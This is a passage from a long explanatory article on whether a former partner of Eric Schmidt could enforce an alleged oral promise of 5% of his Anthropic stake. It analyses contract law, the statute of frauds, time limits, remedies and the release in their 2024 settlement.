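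He may also have had a chance to sell shares in the IPO itself. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook* reported that the company was working on a plan to let existing shareholders sell in the offering. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, provided for sales by "selling stockholders identified in this prospectus". The list of sellers would show whether Schmidt was one of them, though the main press accounts of the IPO do not mention him as a seller.

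A lock-up usually bars a holder from selling shares or giving them away. There are exceptions for things like family trusts and court orders, but whoever receives the shares normally has to observe the same ban. Schmidt might therefore be unable to transfer shares to Ritter this winter, but he could pay her in cash at any time. Bloomberg put his fortune at $57.5 billion, not counting the Anthropic stake, so he could probably raise $750 million by selling or borrowing against other assets.

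### A claim against a shareholder

In every account, Schmidt, not Anthropic, made the alleged promise. If Ritter won shares, they would come from those he or his investment vehicles already own. Anthropic would issue no new shares, so its other shareholders' stakes would not change. The company would only record the change of owner. People who bought shares in the IPO therefore have almost no financial interest in who wins.

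The disclosure rules also help explain why so little about the stake is public. Item 403 of Regulation S-K, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's rules on what companies must put in their filings, requires a company to list everyone who owns more than 5% of any class of its voting shares. It must also list the holdings of its directors and top executives, however small. An outside investor with 1% does not have to be listed.

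Anthropic has several classes of shares, so Schmidt's percentage of a single class could be higher than his percentage of the company. It would still be too low for Anthropic to have to name him as a shareholder. There were about 7.7 billion Class A shares, the ordinary voting kind, after the IPO. If all his shares are Class A, 134 million would be 1.7% of the class and 180 million would be 2.3%. Anthropic would have to name him if he sold shares in the offering.

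Schmidt's holding may also become public through Form 13F, a quarterly report of holdings that firms managing more than $100 million in US-listed shares, including many family offices, have to file. If Hillspire or another of his firms holds the shares and has to file, its report for the end of December would be due in mid-February 2027. The report would list the number of shares, which would settle whether the 5% is closer to 6.7 million or 9 million. It would not show what he had sold before the IPO, and there may be no report if he holds the shares in his own name.

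### Earlier claims at Snap and Facebook

Reggie Brown, a Stanford classmate of Snapchat's founders, sued them and the company in 2013, claiming that disappearing photos had been his idea and that he was owed about a third of the business. They settled in 2014 for $157.5 million, a figure the company, by then called Snap, disclosed when it filed for its IPO in 2017. A third of the company would have been worth about $8 billion at the IPO, so Brown received about 2% of that.

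Paul Ceglia sued Mark Zuckerberg and Facebook in 2010. He presented a contract dated 2003 that appeared to give him half of the future Facebook. Zuckerberg had done some programming for him that year. Facebook went public in 2012 while the suit was pending. In 2014 a federal judge dismissed the suit after finding that the contract was a forgery. The genuine contract, which investigators found in Ceglia's old emails, did not mention Facebook.

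Ceglia had a document that gave an exact percentage, and his case collapsed because the document was false. Ritter has not publicly produced a document that gives a percentage. She has emails about her work, and nobody is known to have disputed that they are genuine. That makes her case closer to that of Brown, who had clearly been involved at the start and disagreed with the founders about what that entitled him to. But Brown claimed to have helped create the product, while Ritter claims to have helped one investor buy shares in someone else's company.

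Brown could also put more pressure on the other side than Ritter could. A start-up that may have to give up a third of its shares will find it harder to raise money or go public, so its founders and investors all have a reason to settle. Ritter's claim gave Anthropic no reason to settle, and the IPO went ahead about a week after the Post published the claim.

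## Whether an unwritten promise like this can be enforced

If Schmidt offered Ritter 5% of his Anthropic shares for her work, and she then did the work, California law would probably treat this as a contract even if it was never written down, but New York law probably would not. No court is known to have ruled on the question in this dispute, and it is unclear which state's law applies. Ritter was studying in New York in 2020 and 2021, but the source who claims to have heard Schmidt's assurance says he gave it in Los Angeles.

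Suppose, then, that Schmidt did make the alleged promise, and leave aside whether Ritter gave up her claim in the 2024 settlement.

### Whether the words made a contract

A contract needs an offer, an acceptance, something given in exchange (consideration) and terms definite enough for a court to enforce. The parties don't need to use formal language, and Ritter could have accepted an offer by doing the work. Under California's Civil Code, reproduced in Justia's *Civil Code Section 1619-1633* (2010), a contract is express if the parties state its terms in words and implied if their conduct shows them.

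A promise like "You'll get 5% of the Anthropic shares I buy if you handle this deal" would be definite enough, because it identifies the property, the fraction and the job. It leaves open when Schmidt would hand over the shares and whether he could first deduct what he paid for them, but courts often fill gaps like these, for instance by allowing a reasonable time for the transfer.

Schmidt's assurance as mako reports it, "I'll take care of you", is much weaker because it is even vaguer than the promise in *Varney v. Ditmars* (1916). In that case, New York's highest court refused to enforce an architect's promise to give a draftsman a "fair share" of his profits because it had no way to determine what a fair share was.

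California courts can be more forgiving. In *Moncada v. West Coast Quartz* (2013), employees said their bosses had promised them a bonus large enough to retire on if they stayed until the company was sold. An appeal court let them sue because a judge could estimate what retirement would cost. There is no similar way to estimate the cost of taking care of someone. But if Schmidt had already promised Ritter 5% and was only reassuring her, the earlier promise would be the contract and the reassurance would be evidence of it, as would the remark that she would get "her part" of the shares.

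A court would also consider whether a reasonable person in Ritter's position would have understood Schmidt's words as a commitment, whatever he privately intended. The business setting supports her claim, because he had given her a job to do on a particular deal. But their relationship weakens it, since couples make each other generous promises that neither regards as a contract.

### A promise made after the work

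The order of events could decide the case. If Schmidt promised the 5% in December 2020 and Ritter then worked on the investment, she gave her work in exchange for the promise. If he promised it in 2023, she had already done the work, and he got nothing new in return.

A promise of shares made out of gratitude can be unenforceable, as *Passante v. McWilliam* (1997) shows. Anthony Passante, a lawyer for the baseball card company Upper Deck, found it a $100,000 loan at a critical moment, and its directors gratefully promised him 3% of the company. By the time of the trial, 3% was worth about $33 million, and a jury awarded him that sum. The trial judge threw out the award, and a California appeal court upheld that decision because Passante had already arranged the loan without bargaining for a reward, so the promise created only a moral obligation. The court added that if he had bargained for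 the shares, he would have breached his professional duties as the company's lawyer. The point about professional duties wouldn't apply to Ritter, but the point about bargaining would if Schmidt promised her the shares out of gratitude.

California makes a partial exception under Civil Code section 1606. If the person who made the promise had already received a benefit that created a moral obligation, the promise can be enforced, but only to the extent of that obligation. Ritter might therefore recover the value of her work but not the 5%. New York enforces a promise made for past services only if it is in a signed document that describes those services.

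Ritter could also argue that Schmidt made a later promise in exchange for something new from her. For example, he might have repeated the offer in 2022 to persuade her to stay at Steel Perlot. She would then need evidence that he offered the Anthropic shares in return for her staying.

### California's rules on writing

Contracts in California can be oral unless a statute requires them to be in writing. The main exceptions are in section 1624 of the Civil Code, and none of them clearly covers the alleged promise.

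One exception is for agreements that the parties cannot perform within a year, but California courts read it narrowly. In a 1940 case, the California Supreme Court rejected a defendant's argument that his oral promise not to make castings for other customers had to be in writing because it had no end date. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024), a law firm's guide to employment law, explains that an oral job contract of several years needs no writing in California because the employee could quit or die in the first year. Schmidt could have bought the shares and given Ritter her part within months. If he promised her a cut of the sale proceeds, he could also have sold the shares within a year, however unlikely that was.

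Another exception covers promises to be performed only after the promisor's death. It would apply if Schmidt had said he would leave Ritter the shares in his will, but nobody has reported him saying so.

Section 1624 also requires a signed document for the fees of people who find buyers or sellers of real estate, but it has no equivalent rule for people who help with investments in companies. Ritter therefore doesn't need a signed document to claim a commission on a stake in Anthropic.

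The size of the deal doesn't change this. Section 1624.5 generally requires a signed record for sales of personal property worth more than $5,000, but it excludes sales of securities (Counsel Stack, *California § 1624.5*, 2026). Those fall under section 8113 of the Commercial Code, which makes a contract to sell or buy a security enforceable without a writing, even if the parties cannot perform it within a year (Justia, *CA Com Code § 8113*, 2025).

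Schmidt could object that he never agreed to sell Ritter anything and only promised to pay her in shares. She could answer that she bought them with her work. The Commercial Code's general definition of a purchase includes even gifts, which favours her reading. If section 8113 doesn't apply, she can still rely on the ordinary rule that contracts may be oral.

### New York's rule for dealmakers

In New York, unlike in California, an unwritten agreement to pay someone for negotiating the purchase of a business, a business opportunity or an interest in either is void. The rule is section 5-701(a)(10) of New York's General Obligations Law, printed in full in the New York State Senate's *Agreements required to be in writing* (2014). "Negotiating" includes arranging an introduction and helping to negotiate or complete the deal, which covers much of what Ritter did in the emails. Attorneys are exempt,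 but she was still a law student.

The purpose of requiring a written agreement is to prevent perjury and fraud, according to an appeal court in a case covered by the Commercial Division Blog (2016). Anyone who helped with a profitable deal can claim afterwards that the buyer promised them a percentage, and the buyer will struggle to disprove a promise supposedly made in private.

The case most like Ritter's is Richard Snyder's. Snyder, a former head of the publisher Simon & Schuster, helped Edgar Bronfman and other investors buy Warner Music for about $2.6 billion. According to a legal blog's summary of the case, onthecoversongs' *NY Statute of Frauds Bars Claims in Warner Acquisition* (2009), he said he had spotted the opportunity, persuaded Bronfman to pursue it, and helped find lenders. He and Bronfman had only an oral agreement. Courthouse News reported that Bronfman afterwards allegedly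 told him there was "no room here for you at Warner's" and refused to pay him.

Snyder sued for more than $100 million on six grounds, listed in onthecoversongs' *warner oral joint venture claims* (2008). The trial judge dismissed four of them, including breach of a joint venture agreement, but let him seek the reasonable value of his services. New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ended that claim too in *Snyder v Bronfman* (2009). The courts awarded Snyder nothing, although he described a much larger role in the Warner purchase than the emails show for Ritter in the Anthropic investment.

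Ritter might avoid the New York rule for part of her work. JF Capital, a hotel advisory firm, sued the Lightstone Group, a group of property investors, over unpaid work on eight projects, according to the Commercial Division Blog. Its lawyer told the New York Court of Appeals that the firm had put in 1,400 hours (*Oral Argument Transcript*, 2015). The court let JF Capital seek payment for advice on whether to pursue a deal, but not for advice in the negotiations themselves, according to the New York Appellate Digest. Ritter may have been giving the first kind of advice when she mapped out the key issues for Amanda Rubin in December 2020, but her questions to Daniela Amodei about the valuation look like negotiation.

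She could also argue that the rule is about buying companies, and that Schmidt bought only a few percent of one. But the statute mentions "a majority of the voting stock interest in a corporation" only as an example of what it covers. In *Freedman v. Chemical Construction Corp.* (1977), New York's highest court applied the rule to a man who had used his contacts to help a builder win the contract for a chemical plant, which involved no purchase of a company. A judge who followed that approach would probably count an early stake in Anthropic as a business opportunity.

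Ritter might do better by arguing that she and Schmidt were partners. New York courts treat an agreement between two brokers to pool their efforts and share their earnings differently from a client's agreement with a hired intermediary, a distinction the Appellate Division drew in *Ostrove v. Michaels* (2001). But the courts usually expect people in a joint venture to share losses as well as profits. Schmidt put up all the money for the Anthropic shares, as far as anyone has reported, and Ritter would not have had to cover any of his losses.

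Having done the work would not help Ritter much in New York. An appeal court there has refused to extend the exception for contracts that one side has already carried out to section 5-701, the Commercial Division Blog reports. California is more flexible. Talkov Law's *Statute of Frauds in California Real Estate* explains that courts there can enforce an unwritten contract that one side has carried out if refusing to do so would cause unconscionable injury. They do this mostly in land cases, and a few months of unpaid work might not be enough.

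New York has a version of California's section 8113 with almost the same wording on securities (New York State Senate, *Statute of Frauds Generally Inapplicable*, 2016). Ritter could argue that she needs no writing because she is claiming securities. Schmidt would reply that she is claiming a fee for work on a deal, even if that fee is paid in shares. His argument seems stronger, because otherwise anyone could avoid the rule for dealmakers by asking for payment in stock.

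### What would count as a writing

Neither state requires a formal contract. California accepts electronic records and signatures under *Civil Code section 1633.7* (Public.Law), and New York courts accept emails. Several messages can together make up the required written record, according to MGM Law's *get it in writing or else business broker or finders agreements*, though the firm warns that this is risky. The messages don't have to date from the time of the promise. If Schmidt had written to Ritter in 2023, "I know I owe you 5% of Anthropic for the work you did on it", and typed his name underneath, she would have a good case that the record was sufficient, even in New York.

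Messages that leave out an important term are much less useful. In a dispute over shops at 432 Park Avenue, a Manhattan skyscraper, a federal court found that the two sides had discussed and agreed on a 2% fee, but it ruled against the people claiming the fee because the writings fell short of New York's rule (ruling available on Justia). "You'll get your part of Anthropic" would have a more serious version of the same problem because it gives no percentage.

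Ritter's claim could also become enforceable if Schmidt admitted the agreement in court, because a New York court will generally enforce an oral agreement when the defendant admits its essential terms. It won't if the two sides disagree about those terms, and a case in the New York Appellate Digest (2013) failed because the defendants denied agreeing to a percentage. A partial admission doesn't help much. In the New York Court of Appeals' *Haskins v. Loeb Rhoades & Co* (1981), a firm admitted discussing "special compensation" with a woman who had helped on a deal, but she still lost. Schmidt could therefore agree that he told Ritter he would look after her, deny promising her 5%, and keep the protection of the New York rule.

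### Which state's law applies

A federal court in California would use California's method for choosing between state laws. It would ask whether the two laws differ, whether each state has a real interest in applying its own, and which state's policy would be harmed more if the court didn't apply that state's law. California also has an older rule, in section 1646 of its Civil Code, that courts interpret a contract under the law of the place where the parties were to perform it or, if they didn't specify a place, where they made it.

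Ritter can point out that Anthropic is in San Francisco, that Hillspire is in California and that Schmidt reportedly repeated the assurance in Los Angeles. The Los Angeles assurance matters less if he made the original promise somewhere else. Schmidt could reply that Ritter was a student in New York and did her work there. But many students took classes online that winter, the first of the pandemic, and nobody has reported where she was when she wrote the emails.

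California and New York both have precedents for favouring their own policy. In *Bernkrant v. Fowler* (1961), the California Supreme Court enforced an oral promise that was valid in Nevada, where it was made, even though California law would have required it to be in writing. The court wanted to protect people who had reasonably relied on the law of the place where they made their bargain. In *Intercontinental Planning v. Daystrom* (1969), New York's highest court applied the state's rule on dealmakers' fees to a New Jersey company, reasoning that New York was a centre for buying and selling businesses and had an interest in protecting outsiders who came there to do deals.

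On the known facts, California law seems somewhat more likely to apply, because the investor's office, the company and the current litigation are all there. That could change if it turns out that Schmidt made the promise in New York and Ritter did most of the work there.

### Deadlines and the date of the breach

California allows two years to sue on an oral contract and four on a written one. New York allows six years for both. The period normally starts when the other side breaks the contract, which here depends on when Schmidt was supposed to pay.

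The date of any breach also affects how much Schmidt would owe. Courts usually measure damages by the promised property's value at the time of the breach. New York's highest court did so in *Simon v. Electrospace Corp.* (1971), a dispute over shares owed as a finder's fee, and refused to compensate the finder for a later rise in the price. An earlier breach would therefore reduce what Ritter could recover in ordinary damages.

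| Possible breach | Oral contract, California | Written contract, California | New York | The 5% at that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt keeps all the shares when he buys them, May 2021 | May 2023 | May 2025 | May 2027 | About $1.5 million, if he invested $30 million |
| He cuts her out at the break-up, 2024 | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 | About $9 million, if he owned 1% |
| He refuses to pay at the IPO, 19 November 2026 | 19 November 2028 | 19 November 2030 | 19 November 2032 | $650 million to $880 million |

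The $9 million figure is correct if Schmidt owned 1% of Anthropic in early 2024, when investors valued the company at about $18 billion. He probably owned more than that, so the true figure may be higher.

If the two-year limit for an oral contract ran from the break-up, it has already expired. The couple broke up before signing the settlement on 4 December 2024, so the last possible deadline was 4 December 2026. Ritter's best way around this would be the federal suit she filed on 24 April 2026. Federal courts can treat a claim added later as if it had been in the original complaint, provided it arises from the same events. Since she already mentions unpaid work on Anthropic in the suit, she could argue that the promise to pay for it belongs to the same events. Even then, the argument would work only if the break-up happened on or after 24 April 2024.

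If Schmidt refused to pay at the IPO, Ritter would have plenty of time to sue, but only if payment became due then. That could be the case if he promised her a share of whatever he got when he sold, or shares once they could be freely traded. In *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996), the California Supreme Court held that someone who learns in advance that the other side won't perform can wait until performance is due before the time limit for suing starts to run. Under that rule, the break-up wouldn't have started the time limit, even if Schmidt had told her that she would get nothing. But if he owed her the shares in 2021, he broke the promise then, and she can't restart the time limit by asking for the money again after the IPO.

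A promise to hand over shares immediately would be the worst version for Ritter, because she would probably be too late to sue in California and would recover little in New York. A promise to pay when the shares could be sold would be much better for her in both states. She would need some evidence that they agreed to this, and none of the accounts of the promise includes a payment date.

Ritter may also be unable to use New York's six-year limit. A California court usually applies California's time limits, even if another state's law governs the contract. If she sued in New York instead, the court would require a nonresident whose loss occurred outside the state to meet both New York's deadline and the deadline of the place where the loss occurred. For a financial loss, that is usually where the person lived. If Ritter was living in Los Angeles when Schmidt broke the promise, she would probably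 have only two years to sue.

### Reliance on the promise

If the contract fails because Ritter gave nothing in exchange for the promise, she could turn to promissory estoppel. This lets a court enforce a clear promise if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. She might say that she worked on the investment without a salary, or turned down a paid job, because Schmidt had promised her part of the stake.

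California courts have sometimes used a similar idea to enforce promises that should have been in writing. In *Monarco v. Lo Greco* (1950), a young man stayed on the family farm for about 20 years because his mother and stepfather had orally promised to leave it to him. The stepfather left his own share to a grandson instead, and the California Supreme Court enforced the original promise. Ritter's few months of work between December 2020 and May 2021 are a much smaller sacrifice than his, unless she can show that the promise also influenced what she did in later years.

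Promissory estoppel still requires a clear promise, so "I'll take care of you" isn't enough. Even if Ritter proves a clear promise, a court may award only enough to make up for what she lost by relying on it. If she gave up a job paying $100,000 to work on the deal, the court could give her $100,000 instead of a share of Anthropic.

### Payment for the work alone

Quantum meruit is a claim for the reasonable value of services. Ritter would have to show that Schmidt asked for or accepted her work, and that both of them understood she would be paid. She would not have to prove that he promised her 5% or any particular sum. The emails are good evidence of the work, but not of an understanding that she would be paid for it.

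In a hypothetical case where she spent 300 hours on the investment and a court valued her time at $500 an hour, it would award her $150,000, or 0.02% of the $750 million in the headlines. At $2,000 an hour, which some senior partners at large law firms charge, she would get $600,000.

A court might instead look at what dealmakers normally charge. The Lehman formula, an old rule of thumb for such fees, is 5% of the first million dollars of a deal, 4% of the second, 3% of the third, 2% of the fourth and 1% of everything above that. On a hypothetical investment of $30 million, the fee would be $400,000. It is based on the size of the investment in 2021, so Anthropic's later growth would not change it.

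In *Maglica v. Maglica* (1998), a California appeal court rejected an argument Ritter could make, that a fair reward for someone's work should reflect how much the other person gained from it. That case also involved an unmarried couple. Claire Maglica had spent about two decades helping Anthony Maglica build the company that makes Maglite flashlights. A jury found no agreement to share the business but awarded her $84 million for her services. The appeal court overturned the award because the trial judge had let the jury value her work by what it added to the company, instead of by what it would have cost to hire someone to do it. It sent the case back for another trial, where she could also try again to prove an agreement.

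In New York, the rule on dealmakers' fees also covers claims for reasonable compensation, so Ritter might not recover even $150,000 for helping to negotiate. In California, the two-year limit would be a serious obstacle to a claim for work she finished in 2021, unless Schmidt had agreed to pay her later.

*On the record, in her own words* (Ritter, 2026) lists fifteen counts in the federal suit, and none is for breach of an oral contract. The last count includes unpaid compensation under California's Labor Code, which is closer to a wage claim. Being on staff would also help her explain why Rubin and the Amodeis treated her as Schmidt's representative, but a wage claim would not by itself give her any of his shares.

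### A claim to the shares themselves

A constructive trust would be the most valuable remedy. It is a court order that treats the legal owner of property as holding it for someone else, because keeping it would be unjust. If a court decided that Schmidt had been holding 5% of his Anthropic shares for Ritter since 2021, he would have to transfer them to her, and she would get the whole increase in their value instead of being limited to what they were worth on the date of the breach.

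Ritter would need to show more than an unpaid debt to get a constructive trust over the shares. Under section 2224 of California's Civil Code, the owner must have gained the property through fraud, a breach of trust or some other wrongful act. New York courts usually look for a relationship of trust, a promise, a transfer of property in reliance on it, and unjust enrichment. In *Sharp v. Kosmalski* (1976), a dairy farmer had signed his farm over to a younger woman he hoped to marry, and she later threw him out. New York's highest court held that he might be able to recover it. Ritter would find it harder than the farmer did to argue that someone is keeping her property, because she gave Schmidt her time and he bought the Anthropic shares with his own money, whereas the farmer had originally owned the farm.

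She could also ask for specific performance, an order to carry out the contract. Courts tend to grant this when money can't buy a replacement. That was true of Anthropic shares before the IPO, but now anyone can buy them, so a court might prefer to award money.

### Contracts between unmarried partners

Their relationship would not make the promise invalid. In *Marvin v. Marvin* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that unmarried partners can make binding agreements about money and property, as long as the agreement doesn't rest on payment for sex. Michelle Marvin said she had given up her singing career to live with the actor Lee Marvin, and that he had orally promised to share everything they earned. The court also allowed claims based on implied agreements, and claims for the value of a partner's services minus the support that partner had received.

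Michelle Marvin ended up with nothing despite the famous ruling. When the case went back for trial, the judge found that the couple had never made the agreement. He awarded her $104,000 to help her learn new skills, but an appeal court later reversed that award. Courts will hear a claim like Ritter's, but she still has to prove what Schmidt said.

Ritter's claim is simpler than Michelle Marvin's in one respect, because Ritter is asking for payment for identifiable business work, which Schmidt could have hired a stranger to do. Marvin based her claim largely on keeping house and being a companion, and judges find it hard to tell whether people do such things for a reward. But Schmidt could argue that the money he put into Steel Perlot, or anything else he gave Ritter, had already compensated her generously for her help.

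New York is stricter here too. In *Morone v. Morone* (1980), its highest court held that unmarried partners can enforce an express agreement, but it refused to infer one from the way they lived. Ritter would have to prove an express promise.

Schmidt's marriage could raise another problem. In California, property that either spouse acquires during a marriage is generally community property, which belongs to both. Under section 1100 of the Family Code, neither spouse can give such property away without the other's written consent. If the stake is community property and the 5% was a gift, his wife might be able to block or undo it. Pay for real work is not a gift, so Ritter has another reason to show that she earned the shares. How the Schmidts own the stake is not public.

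### The rule against unregistered brokers

Schmidt could also argue that federal securities law made the arrangement illegal. Under section 15 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, people in the business of arranging securities trades for others generally have to register as brokers. Section 29 lets the other party cancel a contract that violates the Act, so an unregistered broker can lose their fee. No public report suggests that Ritter was registered.

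Regulators look closely at fees that depend on a deal going through, because they give the person arranging the deal a reason to push for a sale. A promised 5% of whatever Schmidt bought would be such a fee. Ritter also asked about the valuation and passed messages between the two sides, as a broker might.

But she may have been acting as one of the investor's own staff. People who work for an investment firm or a family office often negotiate purchases, and many receive part of the profit. They work for the buyer and don't offer their services to the public. The law is also aimed at people "engaged in the business" of arranging trades, and one investment for one's own partner hardly seems like a business. In *SEC v. Kramer* (2011), a federal judge in Florida found that a man who had received fees for bringing in investors was not a broker, because his activities were too limited.

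Ritter's claim to a share of many deals makes this defence harder for her, because someone who regularly takes a percentage of investments looks more like a broker. If she worked on all of them for Hillspire, however, the number of deals would support her claim that she was on its staff. Even then, the defence would not cover any money she raised from other investors for Anthropic.

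## Whether the 2024 settlement gave up the claim

If Ritter signed a general release of all her claims against Schmidt in December 2024, she probably gave up the 5% too, because by every account the alleged promise came before the couple's break-up. Courts enforce a valid release without asking how strong the claim was, so Schmidt could win without denying that he made the promise. However, the text of the settlement is not public, and Ritter is trying to have the agreement cancelled.

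### The public terms

Ritter and Schmidt signed the settlement on 4 December 2024 and an amendment on 17 December, according to the list of counts that Ritter published. NDTV's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's Ex-Girlfriend Sues Him Over Alleged Stalking, Abuse* (2025), which summarizes a New York Post report, says the settlement required Schmidt to make "substantial payments" to her. *Ample qualifications to run a $100 million AI startup* (Greenspun, 2025) quotes the Post as saying the details "remain under seal".

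A figure for the settlement came out in 2026. Beth Andrus, the retired judge acting as arbitrator, wrote of "$14 million and a payment of $1 million to her parents", according to a Page Six article reposted in F&FW's *JUSTICE IS SERVED*. Andrus was discussing a declaration Ritter had signed as part of the settlement, which said that all her contact with Schmidt had been consensual. Ritter later accused him of sexual assault. He denies the accusation, and Andrus found it to be false in an interim award that Ritter is challenging.

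Andrus treated the $14 million as payment for the declaration. But a settlement payment usually covers several things, and it is unclear how much of this one, if any, was for a release. Nobody has reported whether the $14 million was the full settlement amount, when Schmidt had to pay it or how much he has paid.

The couple had been negotiating over Steel Perlot, so the settlement presumably determines who keeps the business and its shares in other start-ups, but no public document gives the split. The settlement requires arbitration and very probably includes a confidentiality clause. Ritter says in her suit that Schmidt has not honoured the agreement because he accuses her of causing a media leak, according to HR Grapevine's *'Backdoor' access* (2025).

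Ritter is also asking the federal court to declare four parts of the documents void: sections 3(a)(i) and 3(a)(iv), Schedule D, and section 1 of the amendment. Most of the statutes she cites restrict secrecy about sexual misconduct, which suggests these parts are about what she may say, not about money. If so, a judge could strike them and leave a release in place.

No public description of the settlement mentions Anthropic. That is only weak evidence that the settlement leaves Anthropic out, because much of the court record is redacted and a general release would not need to name the company.

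The 5% was also worth much less then, about $9 million at Anthropic's early 2024 valuation if Schmidt owned 1% of the company. A $14 million settlement could have covered that along with other claims. Three months after the settlement, a funding round valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion, which would have made the 5% worth about $31 million.

### What a release covers

A release normally names the people it protects, the kinds of claim it ends and a cut-off date. It usually covers each side's companies, staff and advisers, so Ritter probably couldn't get around a release by suing Hillspire instead of Schmidt.

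Whether a settlement gives up a separate claim can depend on its wording. In *Jefferson v. California Department of the Youth Authority* (2002), an employee settled a workplace injury claim and signed a release that covered all her claims. The California Supreme Court held that she had also given up a separate claim for sex discrimination. Two years later, in *Claxton v. Waters*, the same court let an employee continue her sexual harassment suit because she had signed only the standard form for injury claims, which did not clearly cover other claims.

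Under section 1542 of California's Civil Code, a general release does not cover claims that the signer did not know or suspect they had, if knowing about them would have materially affected the settlement. Lawyers routinely ask the signer to waive this protection, usually by quoting the section in the agreement. In *Winet v. Price* (1992), a businessman who had waived it could not sue his former lawyer over a mistake that he said he had discovered later.

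It is not known whether Ritter waived section 1542, but the section probably wouldn't save her claim even if she didn't. If Schmidt kept reassuring her about her part of the investment, as her side says, she knew about the alleged promise when she signed. She couldn't have known that Anthropic would be worth $1.5 trillion two years later, but not knowing a claim's future value is different from not knowing the claim exists. She would have a better argument if she had since discovered something new, such as a Hillspire record showing a share set aside for her.

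The date when Schmidt was supposed to pay affects this question as well as the time limits. If he owed Ritter nothing until the IPO, he had not yet broken his promise in December 2024. A release of "claims arising from anything done before today" might not cancel the promise. A release of "all claims, debts, promises and agreements" would probably cancel it, and lawyers tend to use the second wording.

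Settlements also usually state that the written text is the whole agreement. A typical clause, from an unrelated settlement published by the California Attorney General (2026), replaces all earlier "negotiations and understandings related hereto". The words "related hereto" limit the clause to matters connected to the settlement. A 2020 promise about Anthropic might be unrelated to a settlement about Steel Perlot, in which case a clause like this would not affect it.

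If, for example, Schmidt told Ritter while they were negotiating in November 2024 not to worry about Anthropic because it was separate, a court would normally refuse to let that remark change the written terms. She could still use it to argue that he had tricked her into signing. The California Supreme Court held in *Riverisland Cold Storage v. Fresno-Madera Production Credit Association* (2013) that evidence of a false promise is allowed even when it contradicts the contract. The borrowers in that case said that a lender had promised them two more years and then given them a document that provided for three months.

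### Three possible wordings

Ritter might have signed a general release, freeing Schmidt from "all claims of any kind, known or unknown". This would almost certainly cover the 5%, so she would have to get the settlement cancelled before she could claim it.

Her federal count for unpaid compensation might give her a narrow way around a general release. California employers can't make workers give up wages that are plainly due, but they can settle a genuine dispute about wages. A state appeal court accepted such settlements in *Chindarah v. Pick Up Stix* (2009), which *Rescinding a release* (Appell, 2026) mentions. An unwritten promise of 5% is highly disputable, even if it counts as wages.

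**A release limited to Steel Perlot.** If Ritter gave up only claims "relating to Steel Perlot", the release probably wouldn't cover the alleged promise, because her work on the Anthropic investment seems to predate that venture. But mako reports that she mentioned a contract in a statement to the Post, and if the couple made that contract through Steel Perlot, Schmidt could argue that she released her claim under it. Her position under this wording therefore gets weaker the more closely she ties Anthropic to their joint business.

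The settlement might include a clause preserving any interest Ritter has in Schmidt's other investments. This would keep her claim alive but would not prove that she has such an interest. A clause that named Anthropic would help her far more, because it would show that both of them had her claim in mind in 2024. A list of the investments in which she kept a share would hurt her if it omitted Anthropic.

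The contract she mentioned to the Post could be the settlement itself. If the settlement gave her a share of certain deals, including Anthropic, she would need the court or arbitrator to enforce it, and she would lose her best evidence if it were cancelled. Nothing public supports this reading, and it is hard to reconcile with her efforts to get out of the agreement.

A general release seems the most likely of these. Someone who pays millions of dollars at the end of both a relationship and a business usually wants to be finished with both, and Schmidt's lawyers would have had good reason to ask for the broadest wording. This is a guess based on common practice, and the wording of a sealed document could prove it wrong.

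It also assumes that California law governs the settlement. New York has no equivalent of section 1542 and holds people more strictly to the releases they sign. In *Centro Empresarial Cempresa v. América Movil* (2011), the state's highest court enforced a general release against investors who said the majority owner had misled them about the value of their shares.

### If Schmidt has not paid

Ritter may or may not have been counting the settlement money when she said she had "been paid nothing". She was talking about the companies that came out of Steel Perlot, and Darmiento also quotes her as saying she was under pressure to pay a billionaire for taking her share of them. But in 2025 she had already accused Schmidt of failing to meet his obligations and of trying to "win by economic and resource attrition", according to NDTV.

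If Schmidt never paid, the effect depends on what Ritter agreed to accept. If she agreed to give up her old claim only once she was paid, she could still claim the 5%. If she gave it up in exchange for his promise to pay, she could sue for the $14 million but not for the Anthropic shares, unless she first had the settlement cancelled. California allows cancellation when one side's failure to perform deprives the other of what they bargained for.

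Schmidt appears to respond that Ritter broke the agreement first by leaking to the press. If she did, and the leak was serious enough, he might not have to pay. Ritter could reply that he can't withhold the money and still hold her to the release. Soap Central reports that Schmidt began the arbitration, accusing her of breaching a business agreement. Soap Central does not identify the agreement, but if it was the settlement, he is relying on it as a valid contract.

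### Fraud, pressure and mistake

Rescission cancels a contract and, as far as possible, puts both sides back where they were before they signed. Section 1689 of California's Civil Code allows it when someone agreed because of mistake, fraud, duress or undue influence. Ritter's count for rescission cites the sections that define fraud and undue influence, so those are probably her main grounds.

To prove fraud, Ritter would have to show that Schmidt knowingly made a false statement to get her to sign, and that she relied on it. A promise he never intended to keep would count as a false statement. Failing to pay would not prove this by itself, because he could have meant the promise when he made it. No public document identifies what she believes he lied about. If he hid the size of his Anthropic stake from her during the negotiations, that could support a fraud claim, particularly if he owed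 her honesty as a business partner.

Undue influence means taking unfair advantage of someone's trust, weakness or distress. The leading case is *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966). A teacher who had just been arrested and had not slept for 40 hours resigned after two school officials came to his home and told him he had no time to see a lawyer. A California appeal court let him try to cancel the resignation.

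Ritter's circumstances in December 2024 were also difficult, by her account. A week after signing the settlement, she asked a court for a restraining order, saying that Schmidt had locked her out of Steel Perlot. She withdrew the request on 6 January. She was also living in a house he owned. But she had a law degree and had already gone to court once by 17 December, which makes it harder to argue that she was too overwhelmed to refuse the amendment. It would help to know whether she had a lawyer when she signed and how long she had to read the documents.

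Duress can be financial. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), a developer knew it owed a small contractor about $72,000 but offered $50,000, take it or leave it. The contractor was facing bankruptcy, so it took the money and signed a release, which the court refused to enforce. Ritter would need similar evidence that Schmidt knew he owed her more and used her lack of money to make her accept less.

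A mistake would probably be the weakest ground for cancelling the settlement. Ritter might say she had not realised that it covered Anthropic, but courts expect people to read what they sign. Having expected the shares to be worth less than they are today would not help her either, because the law does not cancel contracts over bad forecasts.

Schmidt's lawyers filed an 82-page response to Ritter's suit in October 2025, most of it redacted. His lawyer Patricia Glaser later said that Ritter's "own words" contradicted her claims, according to HR Grapevine. Glaser may have meant the declaration that Ritter signed as part of the settlement. Ritter says Schmidt asked her to sign a false statement.

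### Unequal bargaining power

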